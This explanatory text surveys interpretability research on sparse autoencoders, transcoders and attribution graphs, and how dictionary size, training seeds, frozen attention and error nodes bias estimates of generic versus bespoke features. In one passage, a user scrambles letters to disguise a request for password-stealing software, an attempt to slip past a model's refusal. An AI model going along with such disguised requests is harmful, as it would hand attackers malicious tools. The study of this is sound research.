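Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several narrow features in place of one general feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example from Bricken and colleagues. A small sparse autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text characters. A larger one had three, which responded respectively to letters, digits and encoded ordinary text within base64.

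When a larger dictionary splits a feature into several narrower ones, each appears on fewer prompts than the original did, even though the model stays the same. Suppose a feature is active on all 12 prompts in a study, and a larger dictionary splits it into four features that are each active on three. If a feature counts as generic when it is active on at least half of the prompts, the original is generic and all four replacements are bespoke.

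In feature absorption, a general feature doesn't respond to some cases it should cover because a more specific feature responds to them instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using features that detect a word's first letter. For instance, a feature for words beginning with L might be inactive on "lion" because the "lion" feature already carries that information. In their case study, the specific feature affected how the model used the first letter while the general feature was inactive. Adjusting the training settings reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it.

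Absorption makes the general feature appear in too few graphs, and it also assigns general computation to features with specific names. If the "US cities" feature excludes New York, a graph for a question about New York may contain a "New York" feature but not the "US cities" feature. The graph will then look bespoke even if the model processes New York the same way as other cities.

### Twelve prompts completed with "during"

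Ameisen and colleagues looked for splitting among output features. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and checked whether any feature was active on all of them, as a general "say during" feature would be. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and the features appeared to become less general as the transcoder grew.

The trend with dictionary size is the more important result. The language model was the same each time, so the loss of generality must come from the dictionary. The missing "say during" feature is harder to interpret, because the narrower features might correspond to real differences between the contexts where "during" fits.

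The inputs to these "say during" features can help show whether the dictionary has split one mechanism or the model has learned several. If the same earlier features activate all of them, the dictionary has probably split one mechanism. If one responds to features for wars and another to features for surgery, the model may have learned to predict "during" separately in each context. Showing that they all promote "during" would not distinguish these cases, because researchers identify "say during" features by that effect.

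Using a smaller dictionary would make the features more general, but it would also leave more of the model's computation unexplained.

### Whether observed reuse is a lower bound

Lindsey and colleagues infer from feature splitting that the generalisation they observe is "only a lower bound". They detect a general mechanism by finding the same features and connections in the graphs of different prompts, so they will miss a mechanism that the dictionary has split into different features for different prompts.

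The inference holds for splitting, but it assumes that all the observed reuse is real. Two common practices can make reuse look greater than it is.

After mislabelling several addition features, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they also put features with specialised roles into broad categories such as "harmful request" or "notions of largeness". Two graphs that both contain "notions of largeness" may therefore use different mechanisms.

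The second is grouping features by hand into supernodes. Different members of a supernode can be active on different prompts, so a supernode can recur even if none of its features do. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises.

In the three-language antonym example, the multilingual supernodes appear in every diagram, but most of their features do not appear in all three pruned graphs. Counting identical features may miss reuse when the dictionary splits one concept into several features, but counting supernodes may overestimate reuse if features with different functions were grouped together.

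A count of identical features can overstate how much mechanism two graphs share, so it is not a strict lower bound. A polysemantic feature can appear in both graphs for unrelated reasons, and a small dictionary can merge two mechanisms into one feature. The count is most reliable as a lower bound when interventions show that the shared feature has the same effect on both prompts, as the swaps between languages did for the antonym features.

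### Why no size is the correct one

Leask and colleagues trained eight sparse autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features each, on GPT-2 Small and inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. They found that larger dictionaries do more than split the features of smaller ones, so researchers can't count on merging the pieces to recover a stable list.

Adding some of the larger dictionary's features to the smaller one improved its reconstruction of the model's activity, so those features carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. Adding others made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated existing features, which the researchers had to replace with the new ones. When the two smallest dictionaries were compared, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 features had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", which occurs in texts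 on many subjects. A larger dictionary can therefore add broad features as well as narrow ones, so its effect on the share of generic features is hard to predict.

Larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one. Training rewards having few active features, so it favours the "blue square" feature even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

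Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the feature vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

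The Einstein feature is bespoke by any recurrence test, but several of its parts would also help represent many other people, so the same graph could look more generic if researchers counted the parts instead of the whole feature. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the feature vectors, and breaking a vector into meaningful parts does not show that the model uses them separately.

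Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise choosing the size that suits the task. This advice is reasonable for finding a useful feature, but it provides no natural reference size for measuring the generic share.

### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

The type of transcoder changes the number of nodes even when the graphs explain the same answer. In the Copenhagen example from Ameisen and colleagues, the cross-layer transcoder collapsed a seven-step chain into features in the first layer.

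A graph made up of three generic nodes and that chain of seven Copenhagen nodes is 30% generic by node count. If the seven Copenhagen nodes become one, the share rises to 75%. Adding up influence instead of counting nodes doesn't solve the problem, since it also favours long paths.

Collapsing repeated features could instead lower the generic share, if the repeated features on a prompt were mostly generic. Models repeat generic information as well as bespoke information, because the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer and information written only once would become small relative to later additions.

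The cross-layer graph is not necessarily more accurate than the per-layer graph. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen one another over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph leaves out some of its bespoke computation. But per-layer graphs depend on long chains of features, and one missing feature can make the earlier part of a chain impossible to trace. Generic shares from the two types of transcoder are therefore not directly comparable.

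### Retraining with another random seed

Two dictionaries of the same size and type can also differ, because training begins from random values set by a number called a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. They paired the features of two runs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's (1 means the vectors point in the same direction).

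In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) applied the same threshold to the decoder vectors alone. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run.

| Study | Model | Features in the dictionary | Features found in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | About 75% |
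| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 30% |

Dictionary size probably explains some of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they enlarged the dictionary for a single model. Overlap rose with longer training, and top-k autoencoders were less stable than an older design.

Some of the features that fail to reappear are meaningful. Paulo and Belrose found one, in only one of two runs, that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A graph built with the other run's dictionary could not contain this bespoke feature, even if the information it represents were important to the answer.

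The results from GPT-2 are more encouraging for measurements that use influence. Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of runs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. The stable features were active more than twice as often. Word fragments appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to compensate for unstable features being active less often.

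If the same is true of transcoders, changing the seed should alter a graph's node count more than its distribution of influence. But a feature can be both stable and bespoke. Many stable features respond to a single word or a group of close synonyms, and a "Texas" feature could be one of them.

Individual unstable features rarely reappear across training runs, but together they occupy much the same region of the model's activity space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides this shared region differently, so the boundaries between these features depend on the run even though the information they capture comes from the model.

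#### What happens to the graph

The same pattern appears in the connections between features. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) trained pairs of top-k autoencoders on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, a very small open model. Each graph recorded how strongly the features in the first layer affected those in the second. Li then tried to reconstruct one run's graph from another's, scoring an exact reconstruction as 1 and one no better than an empty graph as 0.

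Matching each feature with at most one feature in the other run gave a score of 0.22. Allowing each feature to match a combination of several features raised the score to 0.57. Much of the structure therefore survived retraining, though not as one-to-one matches between features.

The score also depended on which features the graph included. For the part of the graph involving the first run's active features, Li obtained a score of 0.85 using all of the second run's features but 0.47 using only its active ones. Most of the drop came from features that had narrowly missed being active. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%.

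Standard attribution graphs contain only active features, so a count of how often features recur could be sensitive to the same activation cutoff. A feature might be just above the cutoff on one prompt and just below it on the next, and so not be counted as reused. Li studied autoencoders on adjacent layers, so the size of this effect in graphs from cross-layer transcoders is unknown.

### Hierarchies and other units

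Ameisen and colleagues think the underlying problem is that current dictionaries are flat. People may want to describe the same activity as "a place", "a US state" or "Texas", but training determines which level becomes a feature. They suggest that a hierarchical dictionary, with several levels at once, would be better.

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested dolls, trains dictionaries inside one another. The smallest has to reconstruct the model's activity by itself, which encourages it to learn general features, and the larger ones add detail. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Wang and others in which this kind of nesting also made features more consistent between runs. *Tree SAE* (2026) instead learns an explicit hierarchy of features. To test for splitting, it selects the features that best detect a word's first letter and checks whether using more than one substantially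 improves detection. If one is enough, the dictionary has probably not split that concept.

With a hierarchical dictionary, the generic share would depend on the level at which features are classified. The Texas part of the Dallas graph could be generic at the level of "a place" and bespoke at the level of "Texas". Researchers could report a share for each level, which would make explicit the choice of level that is implicit in a flat dictionary.

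Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from features that recur across seeds. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly retrained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. Such a dictionary could make the generic share less dependent on one training run, although leaving out unstable features might remove some of the narrowest bespoke ones.

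Parameter decomposition changes the unit of analysis by splitting a model's trained weights into components instead of looking for patterns in its activity. Shi and colleagues treat it as one of four families of methods for recovering features. The weights are the same on every prompt, so a component that matters on many prompts would be direct evidence of reuse. But researchers still have to learn the decomposition, and its components would need the same tests for stability. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues described the early successes of such methods as limited to small-scale settings.

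The model's own neurons do not change when a researcher retrains or replaces the dictionary. In Li and Subramani's comparison, they recurred even less often than learned features, so low reuse is not only a side effect of feature splitting.

### An experiment across sizes and seeds

A direct test would train cross-layer transcoders of several sizes on one model, with several seeds for each size, and calculate the generic share of the same graphs every time:

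1. Choose the prompts before training. They should include several kinds of question, different wordings of each question and many unrelated subjects.
2. Train dictionaries of three sizes with five seeds each, keeping the number of active features per token roughly constant.
3. Build a graph for every prompt with every dictionary, using the same pruning threshold.
4. Call a feature generic if it recurs across unrelated subjects and interventions show that it has a consistent effect. The rule should not use labels, which could change with the dictionary.
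5. Calculate the generic share by influence, with error nodes in a separate category.
6. Repeat the calculation after merging features that have similar vectors and similar connections.

The merging step tests whether splitting lowers the generic share. If the share falls as dictionaries grow but stays level after merging, splitting is the likely cause. Merging almost any features will increase recurrence, so the researchers should also merge random features from the same layers into groups of the same sizes. Only the increase beyond what this control produces would count as hidden reuse.

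The experiment also needs to estimate how much the result depends on the prompts. *CircuitSteer* (2026) made a similar comparison for circuits in Gemma 2 2B. With the dictionary unchanged, resampling the example prompts gave circuits whose edges overlapped by 0.58 on one task and 0.77 on another, where 1 means identical. If changing the seed altered the generic share no more than changing the prompts did, the training run would not be the main source of uncertainty.

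Training transcoders with several seeds and sizes is manageable for a small model. *CLT-Forge* reports training a transcoder with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors, or 136 processor-hours. If compute is proportional to size, training five seeds at each of half, one and two times that size would take about 2,400 processor-hours, which is less than the estimated compute for a single five-million-feature transcoder for Gemma 2 9B.

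Perhaps no one has published this experiment yet. Li comes closest by comparing whole graphs across seeds, but used one dictionary size for that comparison and did not classify features as generic or bespoke. The "during" experiment varied the size of a cross-layer transcoder, but examined the features for one word, not the share of influence in a graph. Until someone combines the two approaches, a generic share describes a model together with one particular dictionary, and a difference in this share between two models could come from their dictionaries.

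## What the graphs leave out

Even with a fixed dictionary, an attribution graph shows only part of what the model computes. It takes the attention patterns as given, represents whatever the dictionary misses as error nodes, and omits inactive features. These missing parts probably have a different mix of generic and bespoke features from the visible ones, which would bias estimates of the generic share. Nobody has measured this bias, so its direction can only be inferred.

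### Frozen attention

One prompt mentions visits to "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the graph from Ameisen and colleagues, edges run from "Sally" features at the first mention to "say Sally" features and to the output. The graph shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word and not another. In simpler models, the explanation is an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it.

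A researcher would classify the visible path as bespoke because it consists of features for one name, but the step missing from the graph could work for any repeated phrase.

More is missing from the graph of a multiple-choice example, in which the model has to pick the year the Second World War ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865, and answers "B". In the graph, the answer comes from a feature that is active on the words following "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues then found three "correct answer" features and used interventions to show that they were crucial. The graph omits these features, which are probably useful for questions on many subjects, and also the use of a bespoke fact, the date itself.

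In a third case, the antonym prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found that the antonym features seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing where attention heads attend. The influence score counts only paths through frozen attention, so it leaves out this effect and gives these fairly generic features too little weight.

These examples suggest that freezing attention makes graphs look more bespoke than the model is. The inference is tentative because bespoke features can also direct attention.

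### Adding attention to the graphs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain attention patterns. An attention head compares the current position, called the query, with each position it could read from, called a key. Its score for a pair of positions is

$$x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ is a learned matrix. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each stream as a sum of feature vectors $v_i$ multiplied by their activations $a_i$. The score then splits into one term for each pair of features,

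$$a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k}\, \left(v_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v_j\right),$$

plus terms for biases and errors. The largest terms show which features made the head attend to a position. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copy "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Suppressing the "name of aunt/uncle" features in these heads' attention calculation made the model stop copying and predict common names for aunts instead. On the French antonym prompt, suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". This supports the earlier suspicion that the antonym step works through attention.

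In the multiple-choice example, the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and do so more strongly when the prompt calls for a choice. Error nodes still hide part of how the model identifies the correct answer.

Yes-or-no questions provide the best evidence that the omitted operations can be general. Kamath and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, "concordance heads" attend to "banana" if the colour fits, and "discordance heads" do so if it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question.

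The same heads also seem to check sums. They distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23, apparently by using a feature for numbers that are 5 apart. The researchers report attention patterns and feature contributions for sums but no intervention, so the evidence of reuse is weaker than the evidence for the colour mechanism.

Adding attention to the graphs would not simply raise the generic share, because the concordance heads are general but act on bespoke features, such as those for "banana" and "yellow". A head is also a large unit that may have several unrelated uses, so finding the same head on different prompts is weaker evidence of shared computation than finding the same feature. Kamath and colleagues label each head by its role on one prompt and don't expect that to be its only role.

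The new graphs also use autoencoders on the residual stream instead of the old graphs' transcoders, because the alternatives left larger errors. As a result, effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the original prompt. The new method also explains each attention score separately, although positions compete for a head's attention. Any of these changes could therefore cause a difference in generic share between an old graph and a new one.

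Two other projects make attention easier to examine:

- Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space in which heads compare queries and keys into a few interpretable parts.
- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. On ten pruned graphs, explaining 90% of the attention effects behind an edge took 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. The simpler graphs describe the retrained model, which may not work in the same way as the original.

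The OpenMOSS graphs of Qwen3-1.7B, which Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes, may be the most convenient for recalculating the generic share. Neuronpedia has already redrawn the Dallas graph this way, with attention nodes. A researcher could classify those nodes and calculate the share with and without them. None of these projects reports such a calculation, so the effect of attention on the balance between generic and bespoke features remains unknown.

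### Error nodes

The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235 active features per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The corresponding error for the 18-layer model is about 11.5%. These figures are averages over layers and texts, so they do not measure how much of a particular graph's influence comes from error nodes.

That portion can be very large. Ameisen and colleagues describe a user who disguises a request for password-stealing software by scrambling the letters. The model refuses, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what activated the refusal features. The graph shows the general end of the path without its specific beginning, so the computation looks more generic than it was.

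Rare concepts may cause the same bias in ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the error to dictionaries that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might represent. Training minimises the average error, and a feature for a common concept usually reduces that error more than one for an obscure town. Rare, specific concepts are therefore probably over-represented among the missing ones.

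In a graph whose influence is 30% generic, 30% bespoke and 40% error, half of the explained influence is generic. If three-quarters of the error is bespoke and the rest is generic, the generic share of the whole graph is 40%.

The true mixture of generic and bespoke features is uncertain because the dictionary also reconstructs common concepts imperfectly. But the errors contain more than noise, since Shi and colleagues report that removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model in an earlier kind of feature circuit.

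### Suppressed features

An edge's weight is proportional to the activation of its source, so all of an inactive feature's outgoing edges have zero weight. Standard graphs have no nodes for inactive features, so they also omit whatever suppressed those features.

Attribution graphs show only active features, which can hide the reason for a mistake. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues found that some "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features, were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer. A graph could show where the title came from but not why the model failed to decline.

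Researchers can add inactive features to a graph if they know which ones to look for. For the sports questions, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan and the unknown Michael Batkin, and studied features active on at least one of them. They also suggest searching for features that would become active if one other feature were removed. The joint post by Lindsey and colleagues lists how to find the important suppressive edges as an open question.

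The "can't answer" features are generic among dialogues, so omitting them probably lowers the generic share of graphs for questions the model answers. This is less clear for suppressed features in general. A model might also suppress many narrow alternatives, such as the names of other cities when it answers "Austin", and omitting those would raise the generic share.

### How closely the graph matches the model

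The features can also misrepresent the parts of the computation they seem to explain. The most demanding test runs the replacement model without correcting its errors. The 50% match for the 18-layer model comes from this test, which excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still cites the 50% figure.

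Newer models can score much higher on narrower tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for Qwen3-0.6B on prompts from its own memory tasks, so the two figures are not comparable.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the connections between features. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which effects are larger. But a generic share adds up the sizes of the effects, so getting their order right isn't enough to make it accurate.

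The predicted sizes of effects become unreliable over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compared the results. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. In later layers, the directions of the effects diverged gradually and their sizes diverged much more, especially with larger dictionaries. They suspect that frozen normalisation causes the difference in size.

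Influence that passes through many layers is less certain than influence that passes through few. This could make the share attributed to generic features too high or too low, depending on which features have the longer paths.

#### What interventions validate

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an attribution graph primarily explains the replacement model, and applies to the original model only if the replacement is faithful. The paper compares the replacement to a model organism, a species that biologists study to learn about another. Interventions partly address this problem because researchers measure their effects in the original model. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Sacramento" after researchers replace its Texas features with California features, so the state features must affect which capital it names.

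A successful intervention does not confirm every edge in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also kept attention frozen during these experiments, so the results do not capture any effect that works by redirecting attention. The interventions show that a group matters and in which direction, but they cannot distinguish a generic share of 40% from one of 60%.

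### Narrow features that the model may not have

Two experiments with toy models show how a transcoder can make a computation look more bespoke than it is.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a model that calculates the absolute value of each number in a list. The model treats every number separately, using

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x),$$

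where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. An ordinary transcoder learned these two general rules. When one particular list made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also learned a feature for that list, although the model has no special treatment of it. The sparsity penalty makes this worthwhile, since one narrow feature can replace several general ones.

Olah removed the unwanted feature by also training the transcoder to match the model's Jacobian, which describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. Olah presents these results as preliminary, and matching the Jacobian exactly may not be best for a real model.

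The other experiment concerns cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from 2026, uses a model with four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. The model checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer has four neurons,

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

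and its second layer has one neuron, which adds these up, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU again. It is active only if both pairs differ.

A LessWrong post with the same title explains that the cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any features in the second layer. It had replaced the model's two-step method with a lookup table in the first layer, including a separate feature for each of the four inputs that give a positive answer. Each of these features is active on only one of the 16 possible inputs, while each of the model's neurons is active on four.

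The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Once a first-layer feature is active, writing to another layer adds little to the penalty, while activating a new feature there adds more. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while comparable per-layer transcoders did not. The post also describes abstract features in Gemma 2 2B that responded to varied prompts and could steer the model, but had no equivalent in the cross-layer transcoder.

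This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows these models' true circuits. One commenter objected that the Gemma example might show only that a transcoder had missed one feature. The Dallas graph still included the Texas step, and the California swap supported it. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin is harder to interpret, since it could be a real shortcut or one the transcoder introduced.

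If these problems are common in language models, graphs contain too many bespoke features and too few general intermediate ones. Matching the model's output more closely may not solve this alone. The joint post by Lindsey and colleagues describes fine-tuning GPT-2 transcoders to match the model's output probabilities. Fine-tuning reduced the measured difference from those probabilities from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also slightly lowered the replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705.

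### The prompts that researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and present successes from that quarter. If the generic share averaged 60% across the successful graphs, the average over all the prompts could be anywhere from 15% to 90%, because the share for the other three-quarters is unknown. Even that average would not describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose which prompts to try.

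The researchers respond that their case studies are "existence proofs", evidence that particular mechanisms operate in particular contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but do not guarantee it. They also tried to run validation experiments only after choosing the cases, which reduces the risk that they chose cases because of their intervention results.

One sound example is enough to show that a model can reuse an addition feature in a citation, but not to show how often models do such things. Lindsey and colleagues say that even in their successful cases, they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

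The direction of the selection bias is hard to infer. General concepts may be easier to recognise, but bespoke ones such as "Texas" and "rabbit" are easy too. The direction also depends on why each prompt fails. A prompt that fails because the important computation happens in attention may rely on general operations, while one that fails because of error nodes may involve rare concepts.

A less selective sample exists for the 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on 260 short passages sampled from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The published examples include patent descriptions and lines of dialogue. The sample leaves out tokens that the model predicted wrongly or with high confidence, but passages were not chosen for having interesting graphs. Classifying the features in those graphs, including the hard-to-label ones, would give a better estimate than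 the case studies of what share of features are generic on ordinary text.
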